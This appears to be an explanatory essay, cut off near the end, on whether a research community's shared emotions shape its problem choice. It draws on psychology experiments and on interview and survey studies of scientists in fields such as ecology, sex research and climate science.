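# How the emotional tone of a research community affects which problems it studies

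## What is a research community's emotional tone, and how could it affect problem choice?

Researchers can study only a few of the questions open to them. Sociologists of science use the term "problem choice" for a decision by a researcher, group or funder to work on one question rather than another. Together, these decisions form a research agenda, the set of problems that a group or field treats as worth working on. The usual explanations for an agenda are the importance of the problems, the available tools, careers and money, but the members' hopes and fears may also influence it. A community's emotional tone is the feelings that its members commonly share and openly express.

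In a hypothetical laboratory, eight people study how bacteria resist antibiotics. The head of the group has to decide whether a new researcher will spend the year extending a method that already works or finding out why a third of the group's cultures die. This decision is a problem choice, and the group's list of projects is its research agenda. Everyone agrees that the dying cultures are important, since they may be spoiling other results, but nobody has worked on them for two years. They are a neglected problem, which is a question that informed people at the time called important but that got little or no work.

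When someone mentions the cultures, a student who lost four months to them gets a slight sinking feeling. Psychologists call this sense that something is good or bad "affect", a term that also covers moods and emotions. The group's meetings are still cheerful, and that cheerfulness is its emotional tone. Members enjoy a joke about a failed experiment, but an admission of dread would be met with awkward silence. Such unwritten norms about which emotions members may have or show are called feeling rules. The whiteboard still looks much as it did when the head and her first two students drew it up ten years ago. Those three are the founders, the people whose early work, organisations or public statements set the first agenda for a group or, on a larger scale, a field.

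The founders of three fields were unusually open about their hopes and fears. Molecular biologists who had learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins pieces from different organisms, worried publicly about its hazards. In 1974 they asked colleagues to postpone some experiments, and the next year they met at Asilomar in California to discuss safety rules. In nanotechnology, the engineer K. Eric Drexler wrote in 1986 about molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build products by placing molecules precisely, and warned of what such machines might do if they copied themselves without limit. AI safety grew largely from the fear, among a small group of writers and researchers in the early 2000s, that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Much of its work is on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

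### Feeling, temperament and forecast

"Optimism" and "anxiety" can each mean a passing feeling, a lasting temperament or a forecast, and writers switch between these meanings. In *Rational Optimism*, Wilson and VanderWeele (2024) found no consensus on what optimism is. Most psychologists and philosophers who write about it mean an expectation that things will turn out well, but the word can also refer to a trait, and at least one philosopher treats it as a mood.

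Each of these needs a different kind of evidence. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure trait optimism, the lasting tendency to expect good outcomes in general. *Human resource primacy, dispositional optimism, and chest pain*, a study of work and health, had people rate three statements on a five-point scale, including that they usually expect the best in uncertain times. None of the statements is about a particular subject, so a person could score high and still think fusion power is hopeless. A forecast is a belief about how likely an outcome is, and it can eventually be checked against what happens. The only evidence of a passing feeling is what the person reports or shows at the time.

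A person's feelings about an outcome can easily differ from their prediction of it. Candiotto (2023), in *Emotions in knowledge production*, describes someone who knows that a flight is safe but is still afraid. Conversely, a volcanologist can put the chance of an eruption within ten years at 80 per cent and remain calm. Wilson and VanderWeele describe a patient who knows that recovery is unlikely but is glad that the chance is 20 per cent rather than 5. They call this perspectival optimism, a habit of attending to what is good in a situation, and point out that it involves no prediction.

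Suppose a founder writes that catastrophe is likely and soon, and the founder's institute replaces its ten-year projects with shorter ones. The forecast alone would explain the change, since a ten-year project may not finish before the catastrophe. Fear might also have contributed, but showing that would require separate evidence.

The three are connected in real people. Someone with a hopeful temperament, for example, will tend to make hopeful forecasts. Wilson and VanderWeele also describe two kinds of optimism that can be rational, and both make it harder to tell whether a field's mood shaped its agenda. The first is based on resources. An entrepreneur with money, education and past successes has good reason to expect another success. Similarly, a rich field may be hopeful because it is rich, in which case the money could explain both the hope and the agenda. The second is based on effort.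 A founder may expect to solve a problem partly because she has already resolved to spend years on it, in which case her forecast depends on the problem choice it was supposed to explain.

### Why scientists pick the problems they do

Researchers ordinarily choose problems based on importance, tractability (whether anyone could solve the problem with the methods available), career reward and funding. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman has done much to make problem choice a topic of study, and thinks that others have neglected it. In *The Other Merton Thesis* (1989), she discussed Robert Merton's book on science in seventeenth-century England. She observed that readers took up the part on Puritanism, while the part on how interest shifted among the sciences, and how scientists chose problems within them, had much less influence.

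Scientists seldom openly discuss how to choose a research problem. *How to choose a good scientific problem* (2009) describes a profession that expects its members to learn this alone or by watching their teachers. Without open discussion, some settle for problems that will yield a paper in a valued journal, and then a job and tenure.

Zuckerman wrote her most detailed case with a participant, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. *Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986) asks why nobody found sex in bacteria, meaning the recombination of genes from different cells, until Lederberg and Edward Tatum did so in 1946, when the experiment was feasible in principle by 1908. Part of the answer is that researchers did not see an open question. In 1875 the botanist Ferdinand Cohn had classed all bacteria as "fission fungi", which reproduce only by dividing, and later researchers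 kept that classification. Medical bacteriologists cared about disease, and geneticists preferred larger organisms, in which they could readily see the results of a cross.

The experiments also had a bad reputation. After Robert Koch introduced pure cultures in 1881, bacteriologists blamed contamination for almost any variation in a culture, and scientists have strong incentives to avoid problems known for unrepeatable results. A failed search would also have proved little, because biologists now know that the techniques of 1946 reveal recombination in only about 5 per cent of strains of *E. coli*, the species Lederberg used.

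Lederberg and Tatum were both in a position to risk looking for recombination. Lederberg was a medical student and, unlike a doctoral student, did not need a problem that was sure to produce a thesis. Tatum was an established scientist with several other projects running, so a project that was unlikely to succeed would take little of his time or money. Lederberg arrived at Tatum's laboratory at Yale in March 1946, and they observed recombination early in May. Zuckerman and Lederberg conclude that risk-taking in science depends on a person's position as well as on daring. It is therefore risky to infer a field's mood from the problems it studies, because a field may look timid when many of its members are on short contracts.

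Their account includes some emotional words, but it works nearly as well without them. They write of bacteriology's "phobia of contamination", and of a group of microbiologists in Delft who believed that the science needed people who "loved" microbes. The Delft group's leading figure, Martinus Beijerinck, had suitable methods, knew about plant hybrids and had rejected much of the prevailing dogma. He still accepted that bacteria only divide, so fondness for microbes did not lead him to question it. The "phobia" may have been real distaste, or a sensible calculation that messy experiments waste years.

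The case of bacterial sex also shows why a neglected problem is defined by what people said at the time. By that standard bacterial sex was not neglected, because hardly anyone then thought it important. Zuckerman and Lederberg call its discovery "postmature", a judgement possible only in hindsight. A definition that relied on hindsight would let almost any problem count as neglected, in any field.

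### Emotion in scientific thinking

None of this gives emotion much of a role, and for a long time most philosophers would have accepted that. In *The passionate scientist*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (2002) traces this attitude to Plato, who compared reason to a charioteer and the emotions to the horses he must control. In a twentieth-century version of the view, emotion should be absent from science altogether. Alfano, in *Twenty-first century perspectivism*, calls this the "austere" answer and attributes it to the sociologists Norman Storer and Bernard Barber.

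An austere tone has some merit. Alfano cites an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues gave American adults a table of results to interpret. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers read it better than others did, whatever their politics. When the same figures were about gun control, people who were good with numbers did far worse if the correct reading went against their side. However, the experiment recorded people's politics rather than their feelings, and it tested how they interpreted evidence, not how they would choose what to study.

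Thagard holds that emotions are essential to scientific thinking, both in discovering hypotheses and in justifying them. His main example is James Watson and Francis Crick's work on the structure of DNA. He searched Watson's memoir, *The Double Helix*, for emotion words. According to Alfano's summary, the most common related to interest and the joy of discovery, followed by fear, hope, anger and distress.

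This is thin evidence. In *Hot Thought*, a review of Thagard's 2006 book of the same name, Linquist objects that the discovery was too exceptional to generalise from, that Watson was recalling his feelings a decade or more later, and that Crick and others disputed his version of events. A later computer analysis gives the point about memory some support. *Updating sentiment analysis of scientific narratives using AI emotions* used software to label the emotion in each sentence of the memoir. Joy was highest, at nearly 70 per cent, in the preface and epilogue, where Watson was looking back after winning a Nobel Prize. Even a perfect record of Watson's feelings would leave out the people who felt much the same but worked on something else.

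The philosopher Ronald de Sousa offers a better argument for a link between emotion and problem choice, which Kochan (2015) describes in *Reason, Emotion, and the Context Distinction*. People facing a decision know far more than they can consider, so something has to pick out what is relevant. De Sousa thinks emotions do this by making some objects, inferences and lines of inquiry stand out over others. Patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio seem to fit this idea, since damage to the brain systems that process emotion left them much less able to plan and decide. Linquist notes that the philosopher Philip Gerrans instead attributes such patients' difficulties to an inability to picture future events.

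The two camps disagree less about problem choice than they seem to. Kochan quotes Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle and a strict defender of scientific logic, who wrote in 1928 that the direction of a scientist's interests is "determined by emotions, drives, dispositions, and general living conditions". Carnap thought this was true even of physics and mathematics, but he held that the justification of a result had to be free of emotion. So one can reject Thagard's stronger claim and still accept that feelings help determine which questions scientists study.

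Thagard accepts that emotions also introduce bias. In an interview, *Emoções e epistemologia* (Thagard and Corrêa, 2022), he says that scientists are as prone as anyone to reach the conclusions that suit their goals, and that controlled experiments, reliable instruments and peer review help correct for this. Most of these safeguards apply after someone has chosen a question. For example, a controlled trial can show that a hopeful researcher was wrong about a drug, but not that the researcher should have been studying a different disease.

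### From tone to agenda, and back

Tone could affect a community's agenda by influencing who joins and who stays. A cheerful laboratory might attract cheerful applicants, while a student who dreads working with dying cultures moves to another group. After five years, there may be nobody left who would think of studying those cultures, even though no one has changed their mind. In that case, a historian would see the membership change before the agenda.

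Tone could also affect how members rate the problems they might study. The people and the list of problems stay the same, but the feeling attached to a problem changes how promising it looks. Psychologists call one form of this the affect heuristic, which means judging how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. The student with the sinking stomach estimates that three months' work on the cultures will take a year. A colleague with the same information and no bad memories would give a lower estimate, and a researcher could measure the difference.

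Emotional tone can also affect what people feel free to say and what they can get funded. The new researcher may privately believe that the cultures should come first but keep quiet, because raising them would sound gloomy. The head writes a hopeful grant application that leaves them out, and the funder never hears of the problem. Feeling rules can cause this without changing anyone's feelings or private opinions. This is also the hardest of these effects to document. *Scientific Experiments beyond Surprise and Beauty* observes that scientists often think poorly of emotions, which rarely appear in scientific publications. In the interview study it cites, more senior scientists could identify more roles for emotion in their work. Experience may have taught them this, or they may be freer to say so.

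A community's work also affects its mood. Candiotto describes the excitement of finding data that support a hunch, the discouragement of hitting a roadblock, and the pride of a team that reaches a milestone and then throws itself into the next stage. In each case the feeling followed the work, though the team's pride then drove more work. So a match between a community's mood and its agenda does not show which produced the other, and something else, such as money or new evidence, may have produced both. Knowing the order of events helps to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the student finds in March that a faulty incubator was killing the cultures, and by April the whole group is in high spirits. A visitor who arrived in May would meet eight cheerful people with no interest in dying cultures, and could easily conclude that their cheerfulness had kept them from investigating the problem.

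## How do feelings change judgements of risk and benefit?

In the hypothetical laboratory, a student who had lost four months to the dying cultures expected three more months of work on them to take a year. Psychologists have mostly studied this sort of misjudgement with technologies and everyday hazards. When people rate a list of hazards, they tend to rate the ones they consider riskier as less beneficial. For example, they see smoking and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and antibiotics as the opposite. This is odd, because risk and benefit ought to rise together in the world, if they are related at all, since societies tend to ban dangerous things unless they are very useful.

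### One feeling, two ratings

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, attributed the pattern to the affect heuristic. On their account, the words "nuclear power" bring to mind images, such as a cooling tower or an accident, that past experience has linked to good or bad feelings. These feelings combine into an overall impression. When asked about the risk or the benefit, people consult this impression because that is easier than weighing the evidence. If the impression is bad, they rate the risk high and the benefit low.

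Another, less emotional explanation is that people weigh risks against benefits carefully and then report the net result, whether they are asked about risk or benefit. To test which explanation was right, Finucane and colleagues put people under time pressure, which should hamper careful weighing and make them rely more on feeling. Fifty-four first-year psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 hazards, once for risk and once for benefit. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the others had as long as they liked.

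Within each student's ratings, the average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. A correlation of −1 would mean perfectly opposed ratings, and 0 would mean no relation. These figures leave out cigarettes and solar power, whose ratings were extreme enough to distort the result. The difference was borderline statistically significant, even on a lenient one-tailed test. It was clearer when Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation across students for each hazard separately. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 among the hurried students and 0.07 among the rest. Averaged over all 23 hazards, it was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the rest.

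Their other experiment changed what people knew. At the University of Oregon, 219 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and then rated them again. The three texts all described high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit, depending on the group. The texts about risk left out benefits, and those about benefits left out risk, so a purely analytical reader would have had little reason to change the other rating. But after students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Across the 12 combinations of technology and text, the changes in the two ratings correlated at −0.75.

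That figure describes group averages, and individuals were much less consistent. The text shifted the targeted rating as intended in only half of the 657 trials. Within that half, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 per cent of trials, stayed the same in 31 per cent and moved the opposite way in 23 per cent.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment on information with 1,552 people. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.87 in an American sample and −0.84 in a British one. Texts about high risk lowered benefit ratings by about one point out of ten, texts about low risk raised them by 0.74, and texts about high benefit lowered risk ratings by 0.62. But texts about low benefit did not raise risk ratings. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news about risk may arouse more feeling than news about benefit,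 or that people sensibly doubt that a nearly useless technology would also be very dangerous.

The researchers did not measure whether the texts changed people's feelings in either version of this experiment. Efendic and colleagues accept that the cause could be less emotional. For example, people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". The evidence on mood is also inconsistent. In the American sample, the tendency to rate risk and benefit in opposite directions was stronger among people who happened to be in a good mood, whereas earlier researchers had found it stronger among people in a bad mood. Information about risk fairly clearly affects judgements of benefit. A committee that hears that a laboratory technique is hazardous might therefore also lower its opinion of the technique's scientific promise, without having learned anything about that promise. It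 is plausible that feeling connects the two judgements, but these experiments do not establish that it does.

### Fear, anger and hope

Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, argued that judgement depends on the particular emotion a person feels as well as on whether it is good or bad. If so, a frightened research community and an angry one could make different mistakes. In their appraisal-tendency framework, each emotion includes a view of the situation, called an appraisal, which people carry over to new and unrelated matters. Someone who is afraid sees the situation as uncertain and out of their control. Someone who is angry finds it just as unpleasant but feels certain about it and able to act. A frightened person should therefore expect a new venture to go badly, while an angry person should expect to come through it. Happy people also feel certain and in control, so their forecasts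 should resemble those of angry people.

Lerner and Keltner reported four tests in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). In one, 75 students chose between a safer and a riskier programme against an epidemic. The more fearful students preferred the safer programme, while the angrier ones preferred the riskier one. In another, 601 students estimated their chances of events such as having a heart attack or marrying someone wealthy. Fearful students were pessimistic, while angry and happy students were optimistic. A study of 118 people found that fearful and angry people differed most about events that were neither clearly controllable nor clearly beyond control. Finally, Lerner and Keltner induced fear or anger in participants and found the same contrast, which is the best evidence from the four tests that the emotions caused it.

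Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of these studies after noticing that some of the original results were statistically marginal. Their study was a registered report, which means that reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected data. In it, 780 American adults filled in questionnaires about how fearful, angry, happy and hopeful they generally were. The participants then compared their own chances of 23 life events with those of similar people, and chose between programmes to combat a pandemic.

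The main prediction about forecasts held. When Lu and colleagues held the other emotions constant, more fearful people were more pessimistic, while angrier people and happier people were more optimistic. Fear and anger tend to occur in the same people (they correlated at 0.54), and without the adjustment angrier people were slightly less optimistic than others (a correlation of −0.15). So anger went with optimism only among people who were equally fearful and equally happy. A research community that was both angry and frightened might well be gloomy overall.

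The prediction failed for bad events, such as cancer or a stolen car. Angrier people, like fearful people, thought these events more likely to happen to them, as one would expect if only the unpleasantness of the emotion mattered. This is a problem for applying the theory to a field that studies possible disasters.

Fear was also associated with gloomier forecasts, but not with safer choices. Lu and colleagues suspect that living through COVID-19 changed how people answered the pandemic question. But they also point to a similar result from Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers (2022). *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* pooled 28 experiments on emotions unrelated to the decision at hand, and found that anger made people more willing to take risks but found no evidence that fear made them less willing. Anxious researchers might therefore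 predict more trouble than their colleagues and still choose equally risky projects.

Lu and colleagues added hope because it seemed a good test of the theory. Psychologists had classed it as a pleasant emotion with little certainty or control, so the theory predicted that hopeful people would be pessimistic in ambiguous cases, as fearful people are. They were more optimistic instead, most clearly about good events, while hope made no detectable difference for bad events. The questionnaire may partly explain this result, because its author defines hope as a sense that one can plan for goals and reach them. That is close to a feeling of control, which someone hoping for a cure may not have.

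After peer review, the editor accepted the replication by Lu and colleagues and called its evidence mixed (Chambers, 2024, *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*). Even the successful parts concern lasting temperament, and Lu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment that induced emotions. A person with good health and a secure job may be happy because of them, and may also be right to expect fewer misfortunes than other people.

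### Are experts exempt?

Toxicologists assess chemical risks for a living, so they might depend less on general impressions than students do. For *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues surveyed the British Toxicology Society in 1994, and 312 of its 857 members replied. Of these, 91 per cent agreed that rationality suffers when emotions influence scientific judgements. They thought most chemical hazards fairly minor, but their ratings differed by gender and employer. For 27 of 29 hazards, women were more likely than men to call the risk moderate or high, with the widest gaps for nuclear waste and nuclear reactors. Academics gave higher ratings than toxicologists in industry for most hazards.

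A more striking difference was that toxicologists in industry trusted animal tests more than academics did, except when a test found that a chemical caused cancer. In industry, 52 per cent agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 37 per cent of academics. But when told that a study had found that a chemical caused cancer in animals, only 30 per cent of those in industry agreed that it would cause cancer in humans, compared with 39 per cent of academics.

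Slovic and colleagues did not ask the toxicologists how they felt about any of the hazards, so their survey cannot show that loyalty or warm feelings about chemicals explain the answers. Financial interest could explain them just as well. So could experience, since those in industry had done more testing, and 86 per cent of all the respondents thought that animal studies exaggerate cancer risks because some effects appear only at high doses. People who already considered chemicals safe may also have been more willing to work for the companies that make them. Women made up 38 per cent of the academics but only 23 per cent of those in industry, so gender may account for some of the difference between employers, or employer for some of the gender gap.

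The survey suggests that a toxicologist's general outlook carries over only weakly into technical work. Slovic and colleagues described a rubber additive, without naming it, and asked how toxic it was. Those who rated hazards in general as riskier also judged the additive more toxic, but the correlation was only 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in their answers. The toxicologists had many other grounds for disagreement. When they assessed four animal studies of another chemical, only eight of them agreed with an official American panel on all four.

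### Mood and the range of ideas

Mood could also affect which problems occur to people. *A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (2008) combined 102 results and found that people in good moods were somewhat more creative than people in neutral ones, with a correlation of 0.15. Bad moods on average made no reliable difference, and good moods had no clear advantage over bad ones. Lively good moods, such as happiness, helped more than calm ones.

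Averaging all bad moods together hides the fact that fear and anxiety went with lower creativity, especially on tests of flexible thinking. But according to *Hedonic tone and activation in the mood-creativity link* (2008), people can also reach original ideas through persistence, and arousing moods, including anger and fear, can help. A worried group might therefore think of fewer kinds of problem but work harder on the one it has. In these studies, psychologists counted people's ideas and judged how new they were, which gives little evidence about which ideas a scientist would spend years on.

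### How large a shift would change an agenda?

Even a small effect can change a decision if the options are close. Suppose a research group can pursue only one of two agendas. Agenda A would protect people from a possible danger. It is worth 10 units if the danger is real and nothing if it is not. The group puts the probability of the danger at 0.2, so the expected value of agenda A is 10 × 0.2 = 2.0. Agenda B would improve an existing method. It is worth 3 units if it works, and the probability that it works is 0.8, so its expected value is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and the group chooses B.

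The two agendas have the same expected value when the probability of the danger is 0.24, since 10 × 0.24 = 2.4. Worry that raised the group's estimate from 0.20 to 0.25 would therefore reverse the ranking. But if agenda B were worth 6 instead of 3, its expected value would be 4.8, and the estimate would have to pass 0.48. Without some supporting evidence, a change in mood probably wouldn't raise the estimate from 0.20 to above 0.48.

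Worry could affect the other numbers too. A gloomy group might lower its estimate that agenda B will work from 0.8 to 0.7, which would cut B's expected value to 2.1. The group would then favour working on the danger if the danger's probability exceeded 0.21. But the group might instead dislike thinking about the danger so much that it lowers the value of working on it from 10 to 8. With B's expected value back at 2.4, the probability would have to exceed 0.30. So a worried group could move towards working on the danger or away from it.

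Across a whole field, the change would be more gradual. Suppose 100 groups face the original choice, and their estimates of the danger are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.30. The thirty groups with estimates above 0.24 choose agenda A. If a shared worry raised every estimate by 0.02, forty groups would choose it, and work on agenda A would grow by a third.

No one knows whether worry produces a shift of even that size. The experiments used rating scales, which do not convert into probabilities, and most participants were students or online volunteers making quick judgements about subjects in which they had little stake. A research group may take months to settle on an agenda and then keep it for years, and colleagues, reviewers and funders can object. Feelings may influence these slower decisions less. The Australian students who had unlimited time showed only a weak inverse relationship between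 their judgements of risk and benefit, and Lerner and Keltner found that when people were aware of their own reasoning, their emotions influenced their judgements of risk less.

There are also reasons to expect a larger effect in research. In the replication by Lu and colleagues, fear and anger were both more strongly linked to forecasts about ambiguous events than to those about unambiguous ones, and the prospects of a research programme are usually very ambiguous. A community's mood can also last for years, and could then shift every review of its agenda in the same direction. Interviews with working scientists and surveys of AI safety researchers come closer to decisions about what to study, but neither method lets researchers change how people feel while keeping everything else the same.

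## Do scientists' feelings affect the problems they choose?

When sociologists ask scientists how they choose what to study, many of the answers involve worry, hope or excitement. In *How Emotions Make Knowledge*, Brunet and Müller (2025) revisited several sets of interviews that they and their colleagues had published between 2014 and 2024. They use the term "emotional culture" for the shared norms and habits of feeling that go with a particular kind of scientific work. The term covers both emotional tone and feeling rules, and one scientist can move between several emotional cultures. In a single week, an ecologist might worry about extinctions, write an enthusiastic grant application and review other people's applications with careful neutrality.

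Brunet and Müller applied this idea after the interviews, so their article illustrates it but does not test it. The interviews are still useful because they concern decisions people made about their own work.

### Anxious postdocs

Müller interviewed 38 postdoctoral researchers in the life sciences in Austria. Postdocs have a doctorate but usually work on short contracts and compete for a small number of permanent jobs. Hiring committees look at how many papers they publish, in which journals and how quickly. "If you don't have papers over a year, then you are toast," one postdoc said. Many feared long-term unemployment if their scientific careers failed.

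Müller found that the postdocs worked as fast as they could, even without a deadline or a known rival, because they felt that whatever they were doing might not be enough. They tended to choose topics with fairly predictable results that would give them a steady supply of papers. They passed over questions they considered more important, intellectually or socially, if those questions were risky, unorthodox or slow to answer. Some ran a safe project and a risky one at the same time.

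By their own account, these postdocs neglected problems that they thought mattered more. It is less clear that anxiety was the reason. A calm postdoc who understood the job market would also want a steady supply of papers. Unlike Lederberg when he looked for sex in bacteria, the Austrian postdocs could not easily risk failure. Finding out whether anxiety also affected their choices would require comparing anxious and calm postdocs on similar contracts. The answer isn't obvious, since fearful people in psychologists' studies did not reliably make safer choices.

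### Worried ecologists

Brunet interviewed more than 50 ecologists and watched them work in laboratories and in the field. He found widespread "eco-anxiety", by which he means deep worry about an approaching ecological catastrophe and helplessness because society is doing so little. One restoration ecologist repeatedly banged on the table while trying to explain how big the problem was.

The ecologists responded to this worry in different ways. Restoration ecologists ran experiments on repairing damaged ecosystems. They tended to be fairly optimistic, and some of their advice would shock a traditional conservationist. They suggested accepting that people have destroyed some natural areas and looking for what is valuable in the new ecosystems that restoration creates. Functional ecologists built computer models of how ecosystems work. Many of them joined economists in estimating what ecosystems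 are worth to people, which gave them something hopeful to tell governments. A third group had often trained in taxonomy (the classification of species) or worked closely with social scientists. They criticised the other groups' technical solutions as inadequate, or even as part of the cause of the collapse, and remained the most anxious.

If the same worry can lead to replanting, economic modelling and criticism of both, knowing that a field is worried does not tell us much about what it will study. The ecologists' methods may also have come before their feelings. Brunet and Müller write that different research practices produce different ways of experiencing eco-anxiety. Someone who replants a damaged meadow sees things recover, while a taxonomist may mostly see species disappear. But restoration may have attracted students who were already hopeful. A single round of interviews cannot settle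 whether the methods or the feelings came first.

Interviews are good evidence of how scientists explain their choices, but weaker evidence of what caused them. Suppose a restoration ecologist says that she replants seagrass because doing something practical keeps her from despair. She is probably right that the work does this for her, and nobody could have learned it from her publications. But neither she nor the interviewer knows whether she would have become a taxonomist if she had been a more cheerful student. The interviewer also doesn't meet the people who left the subject because they found it too depressing.

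How scientists talk about their feelings also depends on the norms of their discipline. *The Joy of Science* (2015) compared highly cited scientists' accounts of how they had done their best-known work, in six disciplines ranging from physics to psychology. The norms for expressing emotion differed between the "hard" and "soft" sciences, and between basic and applied ones. A physicist who never mentions fear may therefore have felt none, or may just be following the norms of physics.

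### Money and excitement in ecosystem services

The functional ecologists' work on the value of nature is part of research on ecosystem services, the benefits people get from ecosystems, such as carbon storage and places for recreation. This field grew very quickly. In 2007 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, announced an international study of the economics of ecosystems and biodiversity, and the European Commission soon supported it. The European Union's main research programme spent more than 300 million euros on ecosystem-services research between 2007 and 2013. A network of European funding agencies added over 80 million euros of Commission money between 2008 and 2015.

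Brunet and two colleagues studied the boom through policy documents and more than 50 interviews. Many ecologists moved into the field, and there was excitement about it. A senior economist who had left the subject in 2000 and returned in 2006 found too many new publications to catch up on. But some researchers had only relabelled their existing work, and senior scientists who had seen earlier fashions come and go complained that this one was crowding out other approaches. Later, as the methods became standardised, some who had hoped for real solutions felt let down.

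The money and the excitement are hard to separate because they had the same source. When a head of government announces a major initiative, ecologists learn that politicians finally care about their subject and that grants are on the way. Declining budgets elsewhere and competition for permanent jobs gave ecologists another reason to follow the trend. Those most worried about nature were also drawn by the field's promise of solutions. All of these reasons would push a researcher in the same direction, and one who moved could honestly give any of them.

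The economist remembered the literature growing rapidly between 2000 and 2005, before either of these European programmes had spent anything. If that is right, the programmes enlarged a boom that they did not start. But this is one person's memory, and there may have been earlier grants. Relabelling can also inflate the count of publications in the new field, since an ecologist who has studied pollination for ten years can start calling it "pollination services" without changing problems.

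Hope and the need for money could motivate the same project. At Port-Cros National Park in France, ecologists calculated that each euro spent on the park produced 92 euros for the local economy. They wanted a more hopeful message than earlier measures, such as the number of species lost, which had made conservation sound sad and frightening. The park's budget was also shrinking, and they needed to justify its funding. The new message did not win support for expanding the park. Local decision-makers wanted tangible investments and did not trust the scientists' calculations.

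Grant reviewers have their own feeling rules. Brunet and Müller interviewed more than 30 reviewers for two prestigious European funding schemes. The reviewers enjoyed finding new ideas in a tiring pile of applications, but tried not to show too much excitement or irritation about certain applicants, such as those whose approach was like their own. In panel meetings, they treated each other with respect and didn't show anger. Those who worked online were expected to stay attentive and defend their own assessments. Applicants had to follow a rule too, because panels that interviewed them looked for modesty and treated arrogance as a bad sign. Such rules could easily affect which projects get money, for instance if bold ideas tend to come from immodest people. The interviews can't establish whether they do, because nobody compared the decisions of panels that followed different rules.

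### After a public attack

A sudden shock is more informative than a slow boom, because researchers can say what they did before and after it. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed withdrawing money from five US National Institutes of Health (NIH) research grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. The proposal failed by two votes. That October a congressional staff member accidentally sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly for work on sex, drug use and HIV. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all and withdrew no money.

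Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers for *The Chilling Effect* (2008), then surveyed all 162 in 2006. Of the 82 who replied, 51 per cent said they now removed words that might attract attention, including "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange", from the titles and summaries of their applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." Most considered such changes cosmetic, and NIH staff often recommended them.

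Seven per cent of the researchers went further and reframed studies to make them less politically sensitive. One sexuality researcher, for example, switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying sexual health among married heterosexual couples. Another 17 per cent, or about 14 people, dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Researchers avoided topics such as abortion, condom use, childhood sexual abuse and the sexual health of adolescents. Four people changed careers, one by leaving the country and another by leaving academic research.

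Fifty-four per cent of respondents said the political environment made them feel nervous, fearful or even "paranoid". Only about a third thought the controversy had reduced their own chances of getting NIH money, although 55 per cent thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour. Kempner's explanation is that many researchers calmed their fears by censoring themselves, and so could expect the grants to continue. Ten per cent of respondents were proud to be on the list, and another 37 per cent felt proud as well as anxious and angry. Some said the attack had made them more determined to finish their research. But even members of this group censored themselves.

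This is better evidence than the postdoc interviews that something other than scientific importance changed researchers' agendas, since the NIH had just confirmed that the work was sound. But the cause may not have been fear. A proposal that fails by two votes might pass next year, so a researcher could calmly decide to study something else. Kempner's percentages do not link fear to dropping a topic, so it is unclear whether the 14 people who dropped studies were frightened.

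Kempner also says that the survey cannot prove that the controversy caused the changes. The researchers were recalling events from two or three years earlier, and there was no comparison group of similar researchers who were not on the list. Three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, so the most frightened researchers may be missing. Since so many had removed the telltale words from their applications, Kempner could not reliably use the NIH's grant database to check whether research on sex had declined.

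A much larger recent survey, Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026), had a similar result. It covered 4,003 researchers at American universities and colleges in late 2025. By then 21 states had passed laws restricting how universities teach subjects such as race and gender. Twenty per cent of all respondents, and 29 per cent of those in the affected states, said they had avoided certain research topics because of state laws or policies. Researchers in education and nursing were especially likely to say so, and mathematicians especially unlikely. But the response rate was only about 3 per cent, lower than in the smaller survey, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. In its published questions about avoided topics, Ithaka S+R also did not ask whether researchers were afraid.

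### Do worried fields study their worst cases?

The researchers Kempner studied mostly feared for their grants, but in a field such as climate science, the subject itself is frightening. Worried scientists might be expected to concentrate on the worst possible outcomes, and critics have long accused climate scientists of doing so.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), found that climate scientists had been accurate or too cautious much more often than they had exaggerated. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". They gathered earlier comparisons between what happened and what had been predicted by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses published climate research. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres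 a year. Arctic sea ice also melted faster than the models had predicted. The IPCC's temperature predictions were about right, except in its first report, which predicted too much warming.

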